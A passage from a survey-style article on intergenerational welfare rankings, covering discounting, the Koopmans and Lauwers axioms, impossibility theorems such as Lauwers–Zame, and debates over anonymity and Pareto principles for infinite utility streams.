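It is unclear whether Lauwers's theorem covers all positive weights with a finite total or only geometric ones. Strong Pareto and cardinal unit comparability alone do not force the weights to be geometric, since weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... satisfy both. The title also fits the broader class. Other evidence favours geometric weights but is not conclusive. A footnote in the survey lists the 1997 note among alternative axiomatisations of Koopmans's rule, and the abstract refers to "the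 discounting utilitarian rule". Economists often reserve such terms for the geometric case, as Bleichrodt et al. (2008) do with "discounted utility".

Independence and stationarity can both be disputed. Koopmans regarded independence as a simplification, not a realistic assumption. In an example Lauwers takes from Geir Asheim, a planner compares (0, 0.75) with (0.25, 0.25) for the first two generations. The generation at 0.75 is the second worst-off if everyone later is at 1, but the best-off if everyone later is at 0.25. Someone concerned about inequality could reasonably choose (0, 0.75) in the first case and (0.25, 0.25) in the second, but independence forbids this. Cardinal unit comparability forbids it too, because the differences between the two streams are the same in both cases.

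Strong Pareto allows indifference to the endless swapping of neighbours, but the two together conflict with stationarity. The streams (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) tie under this indifference, because both are neighbour-swapped versions of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Deleting the first zero from each leaves (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which must tie by stationarity. Since (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) also ties with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so must (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). But strong Pareto ranks (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) higher, because it gives the first generation one unit more and everyone else the same. Lauwers uses this example to show that a planner must give up one of the three principles. The argument involves neither continuity nor numerical weights.

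It also matters whose preferences the axioms describe. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, point out that Koopmans's 1960 paper was mainly about an individual consumer. An individual may choose to be impatient about their own later consumption, but that gives a planner no reason to give less weight to other people's welfare because they are born later.

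### What the discount rate does

Koopmans's axioms do not determine α. Economists usually express it as a discount rate, r = 1/α − 1. The survey reproduces figures by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber for the smallest return that justifies investing one dollar today instead of consuming it:

| Periods until the return | Rate of 1.4% | Rate of 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 4.02 | 14.36 |
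| 200 | 16.13 | 206.11 |
| 1,000 | about 1.09 million | about 372 billion |

Almost doubling the rate multiplies the required return after 200 periods by nearly 13. These figures are for dollars, and there can be good reasons to discount dollars without discounting welfare. Chichilnisky and colleagues use a standard formula in which the discount rate on consumption is ρ + θg, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and θ measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. With θ = 1 and growth of 2%, a planner discounts consumption at 2% even if ρ is zero. If climate change made future people poorer, the formula could give a negative rate. Only ρ discounts welfare. At a ρ of 2% a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts about half as much as an identical one that begins now.

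Lauwers illustrates the effect of discounting welfare with an economy that depends on a forest. One policy is to cut at a sustainable rate, which gives every generation a welfare level of 0.25. Under the alternative, the first n generations hold back and live at 0.1, the next n cut at full capacity and live at 1, and the forest then dies out, leaving every later generation at 0.

To find the discounted value of the second policy, let b = αⁿ. The first n generations have a total weight of 1 − b, and the next n have a total weight of b − b². The value is therefore

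0.1(1 − b) + (b − b²) = 0.1 + 0.9b − b².

This reaches its maximum of 0.3025 at b = 0.45, so the best plan for exhausting the forest beats the sustainable policy, which is worth 0.25. At a rate of 1.4%, the maximum occurs when n is about 57, but any n from 28 to 108 beats the sustainable policy. At the maximum, the infinitely many generations left with nothing have a combined weight of only b², or about a fifth of the total.

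Lowering the discount rate does not save the forest. The best n rises from about 30 at 2.7% to about 800 at 0.1%, but the maximum is still about 0.3025. A more patient planner waits longer before exhausting the forest. The infimum rule ranks the sustainable policy higher, by 0.25 to 0. A rule of Chichilnisky's kind, with geometric weights for the discounted part, also ranks it higher if φ accounts for more than about 17.4% of the value of a constant stream.

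### Defences of discounting

Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but thought the mathematical conflict overrode it. In a 1975 Nobel lecture, which Lauwers quotes, Koopmans added that discounting merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption that would require a substantial sacrifice now, and called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

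Kenneth Arrow developed the point about sacrifice in 1999. Suppose the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up yields 0.01 units for every later generation. Without discounting, the total benefits exceed the unit given up after 100 generations and then grow without limit. This holds for every unit, so the best policy takes nearly everything from the first generation. Arrow thought it morally unacceptable to demand so much saving from anyone, and accepted discounting as a way to avoid it. At a discount rate of 1.4% per generation, the perpetual benefit of 0.01 units is worth only about 0.71 units, so the planner would not make the investment.

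This is a serious objection to undiscounted sums, but discounting is an imprecise remedy because it depends on when people live, not on how well off they are. At 1.4%, a permanent gain of one unit for all later generations counts as much as about 71 units for the first. The discounted sum therefore favors lowering the first generation from 10 to 1 to raise everyone after it from 20 to 21. The infimum rule ranks this policy as worse than no change because it makes the worst-off generation still worse off. Arrow's intuition seems to support some protection for people who would otherwise bear very large burdens, whenever they are born.

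Lauwers raises a different objection, that the argument assumes welfare never falls over time. If later generations will be richer anyway, denying them a further gain may be a minor wrong. But if growth gives way to decline, as in the forest example, discounting can leave people destitute to benefit earlier people who were much better off.

Chichilnisky and colleagues reject pure time preference but defend discounting for the risk of extinction. Asteroids, supervolcanoes or changes in the sun could end human life whatever anyone does, so a planner cannot be sure that distant generations will exist. They imagine an impartial benefactor who has an equal chance of being any individual, conditional on that individual's generation existing. The benefactor maximises expected total welfare, with each generation's welfare multiplied by the probability that humanity survives until then.

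Suppose the probability that a generation exists falls by 0.1% with each generation. A benefit 200 generations away then has to be only 1.22 times as large as a benefit today to count equally, compared with 206 times in the 2.7% column of the table. The weights are still geometric, but they no longer imply that a later life matters less, because a person in generation 200 counts fully if that generation exists.

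This interpretation also changes the reason for exhausting the forest in the forest example. With the same extinction risk and generations of equal size, the expected number of generations is 1,000. Sustainable cutting gives an expected total of 250 units of welfare, and the best plan for exhausting the forest gives about 302. The planner still exhausts the forest, but does so because humanity will probably have died out before the generations left without a forest would have lived. An egalitarian could still object to the risk of leaving them with nothing, but could not accuse the planner of favouring people for being born early.

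The defence depends on a finite expected total population. If humanity had even a 1% chance of surviving for ever, the expected number of generations would be infinite, and the survival probabilities, used as weights, would no longer have a finite sum. The authors also treat the background risk as independent of human choices, so their discount factors do not cover extinction that a policy might cause or prevent. Extinction discounting is still a dictatorship of the present in Chichilnisky's sense, so the authors also propose a mixed criterion that gives separate weight to the long run.

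## Later impossibility results and arguments about the long-run future

The short proof of the conflict does not apply to finite anonymity, a weaker axiom. Some complete rankings satisfy finite anonymity and count every gain, but they cannot be continuous, no real-valued function represents them, and nobody can describe one explicitly.

### What finite anonymity leaves possible

Peter Diamond published the first result in 1965 and credited it to the economist Menahem Yaari. The result is that no complete ranking of streams with levels between 0 and 1 satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and sup-norm continuity. Lauwers considers continuity the controversial assumption, because it is technical and depends on how one measures the distance between streams. For example, if any two different streams count as equally far apart, every ranking is continuous.

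In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function, continuous or not, satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Their result covers Diamond's case, where continuity would guarantee a numerical representation.

A proof needs only the levels 0 and 1. Suppose the generations are matched one-to-one with the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generations with rationals below r are at 1 and all others are at 0. Let y(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) has a higher value than x(r), which leaves a gap between the two values on the number line.

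Now take a larger number s. If the extra generation in y(r) is at 0 in x(s), swap its level in y(r) with that of a generation whose rational lies between r and s. By finite anonymity the swap makes no difference, and x(s) Pareto-dominates the result, since infinitely many rationals lie between r and s. If the extra generation is already at 1 in x(s), no swap is needed. So x(s) is better than y(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 would need a separate gap, but the number line can contain only countably many gaps that don't overlap.

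Weakening strong Pareto helps only for some sets of welfare levels. In 2011, Ram Sewak Dubey and Mitra showed that a function with finite anonymity and weak Pareto exists exactly when the possible levels contain no subset ordered like the integers (..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ...). The levels 1, 2, 3, ... meet this condition, but an interval of real numbers does not. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026), Dubey and Laguzzi prove that the same condition allows a stronger axiom, which requires a strict preference whenever nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain.

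For whole-number levels, their function ranks a stream higher if it has fewer generations at the lowest level. If the streams tie there, it compares the second-lowest level, and so on, stopping at the first level that infinitely many generations have. The function is even fully anonymous, but it ranks (2, 1, 2, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) equally because both have infinitely many generations at 1, although half of all generations are better off in the first stream.

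A planner can also ask only for a ranking, without assigning numbers to the streams. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists. Zame (2007) sketches the proof in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* The proof starts from an incomplete ranking, the Suppes–Sen grading principle, on which x is better than y if finitely many swaps turn x into a stream that Pareto-dominates y. It then uses a lemma by Edward Szpilrajn to extend this ranking to a complete one that keeps every strict preference.

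The starting point, Pareto dominance and anonymity, ranks very few pairs of streams when there are many generations. For n generations with random levels, Lauwers reports that Pareto dominance ranks a share of 2/2ⁿ of all pairs, and that adding anonymity raises the share to 2/(n + 1). With ten generations, these shares are about 0.2% and 18%. With a thousand, the share with anonymity is also only 0.2%, and for infinite streams it is zero. Szpilrajn's lemma therefore supplies almost all of the comparisons, and its proof relies on the axiom of choice, which states that certain selections exist without specifying any.

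### Why nobody can describe such a ranking

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that this reliance was unavoidable. Lauwers and Zame confirmed the conjecture by different methods, and economists call the result the Lauwers–Zame impossibility theorem. Lauwers's version, published in 2010, uses only the levels 0 and 1. It assumes finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto, which requires a strict preference when nobody loses and infinitely many generations gain.

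The idea is to use a complete ranking to define an object known to be non-constructible. Any infinite set of dates cuts the future into successive blocks. The odd stream has ones in blocks 1, 3, 5, ... and the even stream has ones in blocks 2, 4, 6, ..., with zeros elsewhere in each. A set of dates counts as "even" if the ranking puts its even stream strictly above its odd stream.

Removing the first date from an even set makes its second block the first. The new odd stream is the old even stream, and the new even stream is the old odd stream without its first block. The new set is therefore not even.

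Suppose instead that the original set is not even, and remove dates 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, and so on. The new even stream keeps every old odd block except the first and gains old blocks 4, 8, 12, and so on. Finitely many swaps make up for the lost block and still leave infinitely many gains, so this stream is strictly better than the old odd stream. The new odd stream has only some of the old even blocks, so it is no better than the old even stream. The new set is therefore even. Every infinite set of dates therefore contains infinite subsets of both kinds. Mathematicians call such a classification a non-Ramsey collection, and proofs that one exists also depend on the axiom of choice.

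Zame instead used measure theory, assuming weak Pareto and levels between 0 and 1. If someone draws two streams at random, the probability that a given ranking of this kind puts the first at least as high as the second is undefined. Robert Solovay had constructed a model of set theory with no such unmeasurable sets of real numbers that still satisfies the axiom of dependent choice, which suffices for almost all of economics and analysis. Economists therefore cannot prove that the ranking exists from the axioms they normally use.

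Zame also claimed that any such ranking must tie almost all pairs of streams. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen show that this is wrong, although the paper's other theorems stand. A small change to Svensson's construction gives rankings that strictly order almost all pairs, but nobody can find out how such a ranking orders them.

Lauwers argues that only explicit criteria can contribute to an ethical discussion, and that Svensson's existence proof therefore adds almost nothing. Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, however, think that finite anonymity and strong Pareto are attractive enough to justify using advanced set theory. One way to construct a ranking with both properties uses a nonprincipal ultrafilter, which classifies every set of dates as decisive or indecisive.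 Fatalini and Serafin prove that such rankings can exist even when no nonprincipal ultrafilter on the natural numbers exists, so they depend less on the axiom of choice than economists had reason to think. This is an advance in locating the difficulty, but it does not help a planner compare two policies.

### Rankings with gaps

A planner who gives up completeness can have an explicit ranking that satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. In a simple method Lauwers describes, stream x is at least as good as stream y if, for some date T, a rule for finite populations ranks x at least as high as y for the first T generations, and no later generation is worse off in x than in y. This rule can be the sum or leximin.

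Lauwers compares three streams that all settle at 0.5 for ever:

| Stream | Levels before 0.5 | Total for the first 3,001 generations | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3,001 generations at 0.3 | 900.3 | 0.3 |
| y | 2,000 generations at 0.2 | 900.5 | 0.2 |
| z | 1,000 at 0.1, then 1,000 at 0.3 | 900.5 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks y and z equally and ranks both above x. Leximin ranks x above y and y above z. The Suppes–Sen principle cannot rank any of the three pairs.

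These rankings restore much of the agreement that d'Aspremont and Gevers found in finite populations. Any ranking that satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and a form of cardinal unit comparability must agree with the sum version wherever that version ranks two options. If Hammond equity replaces unit comparability, the ranking must agree with the leximin version in the same way. Rawlsians and utilitarians can accept the same anonymity and Pareto axioms, and neither has to discount the future. Both versions also favour preserving the forest in the earlier example.

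The sum and leximin versions differ on sacrifices for the long run. Suppose a policy lowers the first generation's utility from 10 to 1 and raises every later generation's from 20 to 20.01. The total gains exceed the loss after 900 generations, so the sum version favours the policy, as it would for any permanent gain, however small. Arrow found this kind of demand unacceptable. The leximin version leaves the policy and the status quo unranked, because the policy makes the worst-off generation worse off but benefits every later one.

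Neither version can compare (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) with (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...), because after any date T some generations do better in the first stream and others do better in the second. The catching-up criterion can compare them because it uses running totals. It ranks one stream at least as high as another if, from some date on, its total is never lower. The first stream's total is always ahead by 0.2 or 0.1, so the criterion ranks it higher.

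But the same criterion ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), whose running total is lower at every odd date and equal at every even one. Lauwers sees this preference as a form of impatience, since the two streams differ only by swaps between neighbours. Comparing totals only at every second date ranks the streams as equal, but indifference to such swaps conflicts with stationarity, as the earlier example showed.

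### Complete rules without discounting

Nakamura (2025), in *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, considers completeness, continuity and explicitness too important to give up, and therefore weakens strong Pareto to uniform Pareto instead. The resulting rule ranks streams by their long-run average, which is the limit of the average utility of the first T generations as T grows.

For streams that have such an average, Nakamura derives the rule from finite anonymity, uniform Pareto, continuity and two more axioms. One-generation additivity requires that adding the same amount to one generation's level in both streams leaves their ranking unchanged. Mean consistency concerns a planner who sees only the first T generations and assumes that everyone later will be at their average. If this planner finds u at least as good as v for every large enough T, u must be at least as good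 as v.

The first of these axioms makes transfers irrelevant. For example, two streams might begin (4, 0) and (3, 1) and then coincide. Adding 3 to the second generation in both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which tie by finite anonymity, so the original streams tie too. Repeating this step equalizes the levels within any finite group, and mean consistency extends the result to the whole stream.

The infimum rule satisfies all of these axioms except one-generation additivity, so it differs from the average in an assumption about comparing gains, much as it does in a finite population. Nakamura's theorem also shows that a planner can compare gains without discounting. In Lauwers's 1997 note, unit comparability leads to the discounted sum because the planner insists on strong Pareto. A utilitarian who requires only uniform Pareto can treat generations equally.

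The drawback is that anything affecting only a vanishing share of generations makes no difference to the ranking. A stream with the first million generations at 0 and all later ones at 1 ranks equal to a stream with every generation at 1. So does a stream in which generations 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are at 0 and all others are at 1, even though infinitely many generations are at 0.

On the egalitarian side, Dubey and Laguzzi's *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) studies strong equity, which makes the weak preference in Hammond equity strict. If every set of possible levels has a lowest member, as with 1, 2, 3, ..., Dubey and Laguzzi can write down a complete ranking that satisfies strong equity and strong Pareto. To compare two streams, they find the lowest level at which the streams differ in which generations are at or below it. They then prefer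 the stream in which the earliest of the differing generations is above that level. This ranks (2, 1, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 2, 2, 2, ...), which violates finite anonymity.

If the possible welfare levels include an infinite descending sequence, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., a complete ranking that satisfies strong equity and monotonicity again yields a non-Ramsey collection, even without an anonymity axiom. The same is true of a complete ranking that satisfies Hammond equity and weak Pareto. This makes the infimum rule's indifference to shrinking gains easier to defend, because when welfare can take any value in an interval, every explicit complete ranking that satisfies Hammond equity violates weak Pareto.

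Most of this later work deals with the choice that Lauwers posed in 1997 but doesn't draw on the note. Dubey and Laguzzi rely on Lauwers's 2010 theorem. Nakamura credits a 1997 paper by Lauwers with the axiom that permits swaps within blocks of equal length, but Lauwers's survey traces that axiom to a different article from the same year. Miyagishima, however, starts from the note's characterisation of the infimum rule, and Alcantud and García-Sanz examine its version of Hammond equity. The survey cites the note for both of its rules.

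### Whether the order of generations matters

Full anonymity would settle many comparisons that finite anonymity leaves open, but it ranks a future in which 99 of every 100 generations flourish equal to one in which only one in 100 does. The poor future becomes the rich one if the 99 good welfare levels from its first 99 blocks of 100 generations move into the first block, those from the next 99 blocks move into the second, and so on. The good levels never run out because there is no last block. In Lauwers's version of the example, the good generation comes first in each block of the poor future, and the bad one comes last in each block of the rich future. Moving from the poor future to the rich one then benefits 98 of every 100 generations and harms nobody, yet full anonymity requires indifference between them.

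Critics reply that time puts generations in a fixed order. Given that order, the long-run average is 0.99 for one future and 0.01 for the other, whereas the infimum rule gives both 0.

Defenders of full anonymity can question whether the order of people matters ethically. Goodman and Lederman point out in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) that infinitely many people could live in a single generation. These people would have no natural order, so Lauwers's objection about density would not apply to them. Even in a sequence of generations, a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to count that person differently.

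Another defence of full anonymity starts from the fact that different policies lead to different people being born. If one future has twice as many people in each generation as another, there is no obvious way to match people across the two. Full anonymity makes matching unnecessary, because only the number of people at each welfare level counts. But applying strong Pareto requires matching people to determine who gains and who loses, so this defence also weakens the case for strong Pareto. A critic can also answer that generations can still be matched by date, so a planner can compare their average welfare, as in Lauwers's model.

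Goodman and Lederman themselves reject full anonymity in favour of a weaker condition, permutation invariance. It requires that if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are rearranged in the same way. This is compatible with strong Pareto, since rearranging both streams alike changes who gains but not whether anyone loses. The catching-up criterion violates permutation invariance, because swapping neighbours in both (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) reverses its ranking of the two.

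No complete ranking, explicit or otherwise, satisfies both permutation invariance and strong Pareto. Goodman and Lederman credit this result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Let w = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and v = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Swapping generation 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on exchanges w and v, so neither can be better, and a complete ranking must tie them. Now lower the first generation of w to 0, which gives w′ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By strong Pareto w is better than w′, so v must be better than w′ too. But swapping generation 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on exchanges v and w′, so v cannot be better than w′.

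Goodman and Lederman use the sum preorder to study how much a ranking can decide under these two axioms. The sum preorder adds up the differences between two streams person by person, and ranks the first at least as high as the second if the total is zero, positive or positively infinite whatever the order of addition. When each stream has only finitely many different levels, it can compare two streams only if finitely many people gain or finitely many lose. Goodman and Lederman prove that no ranking of such streams can decide more if it satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and quasi-independence. Quasi-independence requires that mixing both streams in the same proportion with a third preserves a weak preference.

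Quasi-independence excludes many egalitarian views, and more comparisons are possible without it. Suppose infinitely many people each gain 2 units and infinitely many others each lose 1. The sum preorder does not rank this change, but the change is an improvement under another ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and permutation invariance, because every gain is larger than every loss.

With only two levels, the limit on comparisons follows from strong Pareto and permutation invariance alone, and it affects even the 99-to-1 example. If the good generation in each block of the poor future comes first, the rich future is better by strong Pareto. If it comes last, where the rich future has its bad generation, infinitely many generations are better off in the rich future and infinitely many are worse off. In that case, someone who accepts strong Pareto but denies that order matters cannot say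 that the future in which 99 of every 100 generations flourish is better.
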